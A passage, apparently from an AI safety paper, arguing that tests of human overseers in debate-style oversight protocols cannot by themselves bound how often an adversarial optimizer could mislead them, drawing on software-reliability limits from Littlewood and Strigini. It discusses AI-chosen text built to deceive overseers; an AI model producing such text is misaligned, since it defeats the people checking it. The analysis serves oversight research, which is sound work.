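| Error-tolerant debate | The error rate on questions with known answers | The error rate on other questions is no higher |

Only the complete list, with the answers stored, can limit everything an adversary might do without assuming how people respond to untried messages, because no person is answering when the adversary acts. The limit from clean trials is also purely empirical if researchers claim it only for the strategies they tried. Extending it to any other strategy requires an assumption about people, and the limits from extrapolation and simulation also depend on one. In the debate protocol, ε is measured for questions with known answers and assumed for the rest.

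Software engineers can also prove that a program has a certain property. Littlewood and Strigini caution that such a proof applies to a formal description of the program and may not hold for the program in use. No such description exists for people. Everyday experience, including centuries of reading contracts, provides a long record of human reliability, but almost none of it involved text that an optimizer had chosen to mislead the reader.

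Evidence from outside the tests can make up some of the difference, but it has to be strong. Littlewood and Strigini point out that someone who needs to believe a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe it before the test begins. A lab that needs a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 and can run only 3,000 trials is in a similar position. If it relied on Christiano's expectation that a large search would find no attack on a careful overseer, it would need evidence other than its tests to justify most of its confidence.
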